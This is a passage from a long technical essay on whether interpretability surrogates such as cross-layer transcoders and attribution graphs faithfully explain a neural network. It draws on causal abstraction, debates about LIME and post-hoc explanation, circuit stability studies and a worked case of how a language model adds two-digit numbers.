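Ameisen and colleagues have no known steps to check the surrogate against, so they judge its mechanistic faithfulness by disturbing the network and comparing the results with the surrogate's predictions. Averaged over 20 prompts, they found a correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effects of switching features off. This measure ignores signs, so a feature that excites another in the graph could suppress it in the network without lowering the score.

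A second test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. Researchers made the same change to both models at one token position, for instance by altering a feature's output in layer 5, with attention frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed residual stream from the disturbed one and compared the resulting change between the two models.

One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of $s$, the smallest possible error after rescaling one to fit the other is $1 - s^2$ of the squared length, which is 0.36 for $s = 0.8$. The measured error is close to this minimum, so the two changes seem to differ mostly in direction and hardly at all in size.

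The errors compound over further layers. The directions drift apart gradually, while the sizes can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. In the network, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector also makes the normalization step divide by a larger number, which limits the growth. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number recorded on the original prompt. Ordinary transcoders had a smaller error after one layer, but the errors then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

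We can therefore be more confident in a link between neighbouring layers than in a path through ten layers. Yet most of the published case studies succeeded, including ones with long paths, and one reason may be that their tests were less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually disturbed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often pushed features far beyond their normal values. On the acronym prompt, reversing the feature for "A as the second letter" had only a minor effect on the answer, and they needed five times that strength for a clear effect. A prediction is easier to confirm when the experimenter can adjust the strength and location of the test after seeing the results.

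### Effects that are almost bound to appear

Some tests would confirm the transcoder's predictions even if it had learned nothing about the network. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of feature B, so the edge from A to B has a weight of 2. A researcher reverses A's contribution in the network, changing it from 2 to −2, and B's input falls by 4, as predicted. The researcher inserted this change directly into the residual stream, where it reached B through the same frozen attention heads used to calculate the edge weight, and then measured B with the transcoder's own encoder. Because the result didn't depend on any MLP's computation, the prediction would have been just as accurate for two random directions.

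In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues fix the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and let the network run freely after that. They say the result is guaranteed if B takes its input at the end of the range, but only nearly guaranteed if B comes later, because the MLPs in between may interfere.

The first real test is the effect on a third feature, C, which B excites in the graph. C becomes less active by that route only if one of the network's MLPs responds to the drop in B's direction by writing less of what C responds to. On the acronym prompt, a drop in the features for "starts with D" after reversing "Digital" is therefore weak evidence. A drop further along, in the features for "DA" and the score of "DAG", is stronger evidence to the extent that it exceeds the direct effect. The correlation of 0.72 mixes the two kinds of effect. It would be much more informative if reported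 separately by the number of MLPs between the two features, including zero.

These experiments also test only the output side of a feature. Changing the vector a feature writes shows how later parts of the network respond to it, but not whether the MLP wrote it because the feature's input direction was present. Olah's datapoint feature would pass this kind of test, since anything that depends on the layer's output would respond to a change in $p$ as predicted. It would fail a test that changed the input. The transcoder predicts that lowering the first entry of the input by 0.1 will reduce all three outputs by 0.2, but in the real layer only the first output changes. Researchers can run this input test on a language model by changing the residual stream along a feature's input direction and checking whether the MLP's output changes along the feature's output direction.

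### A formal criterion for the same mechanism

How closely must two systems respond alike before we can say that they work the same way? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer with a theory called causal abstraction. Let $L$ be a detailed system, such as a network, and $H$ a simpler algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

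$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

The Boolean network passes this test. Its algorithm has two intermediate variables, $P$ for a XOR b and $Q$ for c XOR d, and its answer is $P$ AND $Q$. We can match $P$ to the neurons $e$ and $f$, and $Q$ to $g$ and $h$. Researchers usually test such a match by running the network on one input while setting some of its neurons to the values they have on another input.

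On the input $(1,1,1,-1)$, $P$ is false, $Q$ is true and the answer is false. On a second input, $(1,-1,1,1)$, $P$ is true. Putting the second input's $P$ into the first run of the algorithm changes the answer to true. In the network, the same swap sets $e$ to 1 and $f$ to 0, so $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+0+1+0-1) = 1$, and the answer also becomes true. The cross-layer transcoder's answer stays false, because it was written before the swap and no second-layer feature reads $e$ or $f$. So the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network but not of the surrogate.

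Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs, or differ in both). No grouping of its neurons matched the obvious algorithm, but researchers found a match after rotating the space of neuron activations so that each variable lay along new axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of allowed translations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. Showing that requires an explicit assignment of the network's parts to variables.

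### When the translation does the work

The choice of allowed translations is crucial. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all reversible translations are allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order.

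If a layer still holds all the information about the input, a sufficiently flexible translation can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from that layer. When someone swaps that value, the translation can convert the result into whatever state makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The translation is then computing the algorithm, whether or not the network is.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. Their task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They took language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and trained flexible translations that matched them to an algorithm for it. The match was perfect on test sentences, but the translations failed when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training.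 With linear translations, the match for a model with 410 million parameters improved roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. Both results give some hope that restricted translations, tested on new cases, still reveal something about the network.

Restricting translations to linear ones is not enough. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first, $s$, is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, $n$, determines the verb, which is "is" when $n$ is negative and "are" when $n$ is positive. The coordinates $z_1 = s$ and $z_2 = n - s$ are a linear translation of this layer. For "the man", $s = -1$ and $n = -1$, so $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0$. Replacing $z_1$ with its value for "the woman", which is 1, and translating back gives $n = z_1 + z_2 = 1$, so the verb becomes "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's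 gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the network doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found translations that behave like this in real models. One made it look as if Pythia-1b, a small language model, chooses a singular or plural verb by the subject's gender. Another appeared to locate the "carry the one" step in Llama 3.1 8B when it adds two-digit numbers. Swapping the supposed carry value changed the answer by ten, as it should. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't normally use those two dimensions for carrying, since other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss.

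This objection applies less to transcoders, which have much less freedom than these translations. A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, and researchers train it without an algorithm in mind. They have more freedom afterwards, when they label the features, sort them into groups for one prompt, and choose where and how strongly to disturb them. They can reduce that freedom by choosing the groups and the size of the disturbance on some prompts, then testing them unchanged on others.

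### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation has been tested carefully, other explanations may pass the same tests. Much of the evidence concerns circuits in a broader sense: subsets of a network's attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them that are enough to produce some behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 such circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The extraction was run three times in each model for each of five sets of tokens, four from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and one mixed.

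The models seem to copy rare and common tokens in the same way, even though the circuits for them contained different connections. Circuits found on one frequency band also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions on the same band also produced different circuits. The circuits probably differ because a network has several routes for the same information, and the algorithm that removes unnecessary connections keeps one or another more or less by chance.

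To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair, depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct experiments confirmed that copying and recall used different components. The main result can't rule out differences at a finer level, such as between features inside one MLP.

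The way researchers score a circuit can hide its flaws as an explanation. The circuit's accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher if they keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, rather than only the connections the algorithm selected. Much of the performance then comes from connections that the explanation leaves out.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They repeatedly resampled the data and reran the extraction, and found that small changes in data or settings gave very different circuits. Part of the variation existed before extraction, because the effect of the same connection differed a lot between inputs. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

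We should be cautious about claiming that one particular path in an attribution graph is the mechanism. Even finding the same path with two separately trained transcoders doesn't prove it, because two cross-layer transcoders trained with the same penalty could both learn the same lookup table.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

An online discussion of the Boolean study focused on this question. One reader wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the network give different answers, and said that an unfaithful circuit matters only insofar as it causes wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. There are no wrong predictions on the 16 inputs in the study.

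One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than that. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input, even unfamiliar ones, and still work differently. Another reader asked whether it matters that a circuit has one step if one step is enough to do the task. The researcher answered that a transcoder is meant to show people how the original model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction alone doesn't do that.

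In the Boolean case, allowing values between −1 and 1 makes it easy to find inputs of the kind the first reader asked for. For $(0.8,-0.8,0.8,-0.8)$, the network has $e = g = 0.6$, so $i = 0.2$. A simple lookup feature could respond when $a-b+c-d$ is above 3 and write a quarter of that sum as the answer. It would be correct on the original input, where the sum is 4, but here it would give 0.8 instead of 0.2. The wrong mechanism leads to a wrong prediction on an input that nobody had checked. The simplified bracket models of Friedman and colleagues failed in a similar way on new strings.

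The first reader's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a network's output, but nobody can test every input, so evidence about the steps still helps in judging the untested ones. The standard is too weak for someone who wants to change the network. An engineer who trusted the lookup table would expect erasing $e$ between the layers to leave the answer unchanged, but doing so would break the network. The standard is also too weak for someone who wants to monitor an intermediate step, because a surrogate that skips the step can't be used to monitor it. Similarly, the two multipliers would give different answers if someone damaged the part that adds, since one uses it far more often than the other. The reader and the researcher mostly disagree about which claims a replacement model should support.

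## Whether explaining the replacement explains the network

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about this question several years before anyone built a cross-layer transcoder. Their examples were local surrogates such as LIME, applied to classifiers that help with loan decisions and medical diagnoses. Critics objected that explaining the surrogate doesn't explain the classifier. Most defenders answered that scientists routinely learn about the world from simplified models. The same argument applies to replacement models, although they differ from LIME in ways that weaken some of the objections.

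### Either the original or wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate's explanations of a classifier must be wrong. A surrogate that matched the classifier exactly would make the classifier unnecessary, and any other surrogate misdescribes it somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that we can't trust its explanations if we don't know which ones are correct.

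Even very high agreement would not satisfy her. Her example is a score that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such scores use age and criminal history but not race, though race is correlated with both in all the datasets she has worked with.

Suppose a score flags everyone with three or more earlier arrests. In a group of 500 Black and 500 white people, 400 of the Black people and 100 of the white people have that many. A surrogate that flags people for being Black would match the score for 800 of the 1,000 people. It predicts the score fairly well but wrongly describes how the score works, because changing a person's recorded race would not change the score.

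Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If a score falls steeply with age among young people and then levels off, a straight line fits the scores poorly, and a variable correlated with age can account for part of the error. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through such correlations. She would like people to call these surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

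She recommends using a readable model from the start. Three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This advice is hard to follow for language models, since nobody knows of a readable model that can write essays, so the dilemma still applies to them.

The first half of the dilemma depends on what we mean by a perfect match. A surrogate could match every output and still work differently, as Rudin's own example shows. But a company could then deploy the surrogate instead, and the surrogate's steps would be the steps of the system in use. A replacement model that agrees with its network on half of a set of test prompts falls far short of matching every output.

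The second half is most serious when nobody can tell which explanations are wrong. A researcher with the network's weights can run both models on any prompt and compare their outputs. Error nodes also mark where the transcoder failed, as in the graph for the scrambled malware request. The recidivism example is a harder problem for replacement models because the stated reason is wrong even though the outputs agree.

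### The rationalization objection

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that the rationale a surrogate supplies after a decision may have no causal connection with what the black box did. A doctor who reads this rationale gets what they call "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the system works. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen describe the algorithms that produce such explanations as "insincere-by-design".

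Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials than for explanations. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them. For decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, Babic and colleagues prefer a readable model even if it is less accurate. They make an exception for researchers who use approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses and then test them. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use attribution graphs this way, so the objection applies mainly to people who publish a graph without testing the hypotheses it suggests.

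Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend approximate explanations but don't claim that they solve the whole problem. They say that approximations can improve a doctor's functional understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. A surrogate could do all of this without sharing any of the black box's steps, so these benefits don't support claims about the black box's mechanism.

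Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the rationalization objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original.
2. The surrogate is an imperfect representation of the original, and sometimes makes different predictions.
3. If both of these are true, the surrogate probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

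Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models that misrepresent their targets often help people understand them.

### Models with known limits

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) compares surrogates with scientific models. Scientists use local approximations that accurately describe the phenomena they care about but may fail elsewhere. A surrogate can be equally useful to an expert who knows where it breaks down, or to a technician who uses it only for tasks it has been tested on. Outside those limits, it can give false assurance.

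*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by the same three authors, illustrates the danger. It plots a score as a function of an input, then approximates the curve around one point with simple models at different scales. None of these models would help a person who wanted to lower their score to −10. The model that is exact at the point predicts a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Two others predict a score of 0 for every input. A fourth predicts −10 at an input near 0.9, where the curve has a peak.

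The comparison is flawed because scientists usually have some way to work out the limits of their approximations. An engineer who uses Newton's laws for a car travelling at 30 metres per second can calculate from relativity that the error in its kinetic energy is under one part in a hundred trillion. A user of LIME has no second theory for calculating where its linear approximation stops being accurate.

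Researchers have no such theory for transcoders either, but like the technician, they can limit each finding to the range their tests cover.

### Why the gas law's false assumption is harmless

Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ to the amount of gas $n$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, which is false of every real gas. Philosophers call a deliberate misrepresentation like this an idealization. Yet someone who learns the law understands better why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day.

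According to Fleisher, idealizations can make a model simple enough to grasp. They can show that something makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero attraction between molecules. They can also leave out things that do make a difference, so that one pattern stands out. For example, vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a game in which helping those who help you benefits you in the long run. The game's population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are nothing like this, but the simplification makes the effect of returning favours easy to see.

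Fleisher thinks LIME has all these virtues. It replaces a complicated function with a linear one, greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affect the answer, and ignores large changes to the input. One could defend an attribution graph similarly. It leaves out what determines where the attention heads attend, even though this matters, to show what happens to the information they move.

The strongest objection is that physicists know what the gas law leaves out and why they can usually ignore it. They can write the corrections as a series:

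$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \cdots$$

Here $B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and on the forces between the molecules. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the first correction is about −0.005, so ignoring it causes an error of about half a percent. At fifty times that density it is about −0.25, so a physicist would use a different equation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, stresses that physicists can derive these corrections from a more detailed theory and show that they are almost zero under ordinary conditions.

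She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Like the gas law's assumption, it simplified the model, but it distorted something that mattered to the question the model was meant to answer.

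Fleisher replies that scientists often have no independent way to check their models. They can understand the evolution of bats or the interactions of subatomic particles only through models, and they trust the models that predict and explain well. Fleisher thinks surrogates should meet the same standard but admits that many may not meet it yet, partly because LIME and a similar method called SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most for the same decision. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no surrogate could ever provide understanding, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate does.

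Like the series, an error node supplies a correction, but only for one prompt. A physicist can calculate $B$ from the forces between molecules and then predict the correction at a new density, whereas an interpretability researcher has to measure the error again for each new prompt.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target limits what we can learn from the model more than its complexity does. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. She was writing about neural networks as models of the world. For example, a network that recognizes skin cancer can help doctors understand the disease if medical research supports a connection between the disease and the visual patterns the network uses. For this reason, Sullivan later described the problem of opacity as largely external to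 the model.

On her view, as *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) summarizes it, a machine-learning model provides only a how-possibly explanation until someone reduces this uncertainty. Such an explanation describes a way something could happen, whether or not it does happen that way. An untested attribution graph fits this description well.

LIME has no internal parts, so researchers can test it only by changing the classifier's inputs and watching its outputs. With a cross-layer transcoder, they can also intervene on its features' directions inside the original network. Babic and colleagues' rationalization objection is that surrogate explanations may have no causal connection with the decision. When such interventions succeed, as in the acronym experiment, they weaken this objection considerably.

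The objection still holds for the connections nobody has tested, and wherever a cross-layer transcoder has merged several steps into one.

Good evidence linking the surrogate to the network may not be enough to explain the network's answer. A person also has to understand the surrogate, which for a large graph means sorting its nodes into groups. The evidence then has to cover the groups as well as the features. Tests on whole groups support the simplified explanation more directly than they support any single feature in it.

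### Sullivan's test for idealizations

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan proposes a way to separate successful idealizations from deceptive ones. She starts with the purpose of the explanation, as the FDA starts with a context of use. She then asks what kind of idealization the method aims at, what rule would show that it has succeeded, and whether readers of the explanation will recognize it as an idealization. Physicists know which parts of the gas law are false, but a rejected loan applicant may not know that LIME fitted a linear model to a nonlinear one.

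Her main example is minimalist idealization, which may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She considers two rules for checking this. The first, which she calls map, requires the surrogate $e$ to give the same output as the black box $b$ for every input:

$$e(x) = b(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

LIME and SHAP fail this rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best surrogate method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Even a surrogate that met the rule would not be enough, because users want to know why the black box produces its outputs as well as what they are.

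The second rule, elimination, checks the reasons for a single decision. Let $X$ be all the input features and $I$ the ones that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Removing any of the irrelevant ones from the black box's input should leave its decision unchanged:

$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I.$$

Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests this rule directly, but researchers have built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. This suggests that neither method reliably satisfies the rule. Sullivan also considers weaker versions that require a rule to hold only with high probability. These might be enough for finding bugs, but a person who wants the actual reason for a decision may not be satisfied with the most probable one.

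We can adapt the elimination rule to attribution graphs by letting $I$ be the features that the software pruned. The rule must then hold for every combination of these features. Suppose the network gives "DAG" a score of 5 and its nearest rival 4. The graph omits two features, one of which adds 2 to the score of "DAG" while the other subtracts 2. Removing both from the network leaves "DAG" at 5, so it still wins, but removing only the first lowers it to 3, so it loses. An experiment that removed everything outside the graph at once would miss this. With 20 omitted features, there are about a million combinations, so in practice researchers would have to sample them or search for the most damaging ones.

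Attribution graphs probably fail this test as explanations of how the network produces a whole answer, because they leave out how it computes its attention patterns. They are more likely to pass as explanations of what the network does when those patterns are held fixed.

Sullivan suggests using several surrogates if no single one passes. Chemists, for instance, use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each is good at different things. Interpretability researchers who compare graphs from different transcoders would still have to decide what to conclude when the graphs give different explanations. This happened with graphs of why Gemma 2 continues the MIT License with "sell".

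### Fitting every observation and claiming nothing more

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, make no claims about inner workings. They draw on constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen presented in 1980. On this view, a scientist can accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist. The scientist need only believe that the theory is right about everything observable and commit to working with it.

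Müller and colleagues likewise require a surrogate to agree with the black box on every recorded observation. Its builders also have to document how they made it and supply a procedure for repairing it whenever a new observation doesn't fit.

They demonstrate this with a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. For each animal, LIME picks out up to three measurements that counted in favour of the network's answer. The algorithm that builds the surrogate then looks for a box, such as a certain range of diameters combined with a certain range of weights, that contains the animal and has the right label. If there isn't one, the algorithm stretches an existing box or makes a new one for that animal alone. If the animal is in a box with the wrong label, the algorithm breaks up that box and moves the animals in it to other boxes.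 When two animals have identical values on the chosen measurements but different labels, the algorithm allows one more measurement per box and rebuilds the surrogate from the beginning.

The resulting surrogate fits every observation by construction, much as an emulator fits its training runs. A surrogate with a separate box for every animal would also meet Müller and colleagues' standard, and they accept that this standard guarantees nothing about new cases. Van Fraassen's own standard is stricter because it covers everything observable, including what nobody ever observes. Müller and colleagues' surrogate also can't classify a new animal without the network, because LIME has to run the network on 5,000 altered copies to choose the measurements.

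Müller and colleagues point out that several surrogates can match a black box perfectly while using different internal logic, so a match alone would not satisfy someone who wants to know the mechanism. They add LIME's scores to the observations to narrow the choice of surrogate, but they don't claim that this reveals the network's real reasoning.

This kind of modesty is an odd fit for neural networks, though, because van Fraassen was concerned with things that people cannot observe, and a researcher with a network's weights can read every number inside it. The record of observations can include the MLPs' outputs and the results of interventions. For the hand-built Boolean network, a single record of what happens when $e$ is set to 0 would rule out the lookup table. An empiricist who recorded enough interventions would require nearly everything that a believer in mechanisms does.

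A believer in mechanisms and an empiricist would still disagree about two transcoders that passed all the same tests with different features. The believer would ask which features are the real ones, and the empiricist would choose whichever set is easier to interpret.

A cross-layer transcoder fails the strict standard because it doesn't reconstruct the MLPs' outputs exactly. A local replacement model meets the standard for the undisturbed run on one prompt, but only because it stores the transcoder's errors from that run.

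### Graphs made from the network's own neurons

If the transcoder is the source of these doubts, one solution is to do without it. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons, which are part of the network itself. In the models they studied, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and kept only the most active units at each token.

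On 30 prompts, with between 10 and 100 active units per token, the neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope, a set of transcoders published by Google, but scored at least as high as graphs from another common type of transcoder. Including all the neurons would give a score of 1, because nothing would be missing, but the graph would be far too large to read.

They also found that some transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. This is more troubling for replacement models. Two-thirds of the way through the networks, these copies accounted for 38% to 83% of feature activations, depending on the transcoder. The copies were much rarer in early layers.

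Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's to see how well the features captured the MLP's computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron copies alone matched the MLP's Jacobian equally well, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. This is some evidence that the other features reproduce the MLP's output in a different way than the MLP computes it. It isn't conclusive, because a perfect match with the Jacobian may not be desirable in a readable surrogate, and they didn't intervene on these features to test their faithfulness more generally.

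They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 of them had a close counterpart in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a counterpart. If most of the features in an explanation depend on the starting weights, the explanation begins to look like one of Babic and colleagues' rationalizations. A defender could reply that two transcoders may divide the same output in different but equally accurate ways. And a second type of transcoder did learn a substantial number of stable features that weren't neuron copies.

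The results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary. In two of these transcoders, features that wrote more strongly to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. We would expect this if those features were shortcuts, but they could also represent something spread over many neurons.

Neurons also have drawbacks, as they are often less specific than transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular pairs of words, such as "social security". For about 76% of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair. This almost never happened with neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Some transcoder features combine a few neurons and respond more specifically to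 red. The researchers are unsure how far the network itself represents such concepts as separate units.

A neuron graph is still an approximation, and the most active neurons predict well only with the help of the trained linear map, which is not part of the original network. A neuron's strongest activations are often easy to label, but its weaker ones are less coherent. Using neurons therefore ensures that the graph's parts exist in the original network, but it remains uncertain what they mean and whether the missing ones matter.

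### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues (2025) came closer to following Rudin's advice. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to few others. For each narrow task, they then pruned the network down to a small circuit. They found that these circuits were smaller than those from ordinary networks with the same performance, and that people could understand them.

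This works only for networks trained to be sparse. To study an existing network, Gao and colleagues also trained maps between its activations and the activations of a sparse network, which makes the sparse network another surrogate. A pruned circuit is also a surrogate, because it stands in for the whole sparse network, and it can mislead in the same ways.

A researcher repeated the work on small models, largely confirmed that sparse networks have smaller circuits, and then checked whether the circuits were faithful. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

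One network chose the right pronoun on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been using the first name. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the resulting circuits did well on the original kind of prompt. Many of those 77 were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender, so they were using the second name. This is the same mistake as in Rudin's recidivism example, even though every part of each circuit came from the network it was meant to explain.

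Pruning could even produce behaviour that the network didn't have. In another test, the researcher pruned a network to follow a nonsensical pattern, continuing sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit with about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical behaviour was only a little harder to produce.

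One possible cause is normalization. Pruning reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization step divides by a smaller number and magnifies the few contributions that remain. Holding the divisors at their original values led to larger circuits. These generalized better in the larger of two networks but worse in the smaller one, so normalization can't be the only cause.

These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The researcher also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Attribution graphs may have less of this problem because the software that prunes them doesn't search for the nodes that give the best task score, but the researcher hadn't tested this.

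In reply, another researcher suggested removing random or deliberately damaging combinations of the omitted parts, which would be a practical version of Sullivan's elimination rule. The search for damaging combinations needs limits, because a search tailored to each input can exploit noise and break even a faithful circuit. The researcher's group therefore requires the search to choose one combination for a batch of inputs.

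## A worked assessment: how one model adds two-digit numbers

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. From the attribution graph, they concluded that the model works out the last digit of the sum separately from its rough size, then combines them. This finding is easier to check than most findings from replacement models, but how well the evidence supports it depends on how broadly one states it.

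### Two paths to 95

Most of the work in the graph happens at the "=" token, where attention heads have brought information about both numbers. To find out what the features there respond to, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. They then drew an operand plot for each feature, which is a grid of 100 by 100 squares showing how active the feature was on each sum. The main kinds of feature have distinctive plots:

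| Kind of feature | What it responds to | Pattern in the plot | Example for 36+59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | One of the two numbers | Stripes | Adding a number that ends in 9 |
| Lookup table | A condition on each number | Points or patches | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | The total | Diagonal lines | The sum ends in 5 |

On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and for adding a number ending in 9 activate the lookup-table feature for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other, less precise path, a feature for adding about 57 activates a lookup-table feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates a feature for sums of about 92. Together, the two paths activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

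The last digit and a rough size are enough to determine the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with that last digit. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The simplified graph has no step that carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, which is the method people learn at school.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why a network would need a step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum. A feature, like a neuron, adds up its inputs and switches on above a threshold. Suppose the first number contributes $p(a)$ to this total and the second contributes $q(b)$. Then

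$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

If the feature switches on for both 1+4 and 2+3, each bracket on the left is above the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be above it too. The feature then also switches on for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't be a detector of sums equal to 5. This is good evidence that the network has some intermediate step, but that step doesn't have to be a lookup table.

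### One claim in three strengths

The narrowest version of the claim is that Haiku computes 36+59 along these two paths. A broader version covers all 10,000 sums on the grid, and the broadest covers addition in general. The evidence for each is as follows:

| | 36+59 | All 10,000 sums | Addition in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Exact by construction, so uninformative; not measured without the stored errors | Haiku gets every sum right; the replacement model's answers were not measured | Not measured |
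| Remaining error | Not measured for the simplified graph | Not measured | 21.7% reconstruction error on average, with no separate figure for addition |
| Range | One sum | Feature activity on every sum, in one prompt format | A few examples from other kinds of text |
| Mechanism | Suppression experiments with attention fixed | Weights between transcoder features; no suppression experiments beyond 36+59 | One suppression experiment, on a journal citation |

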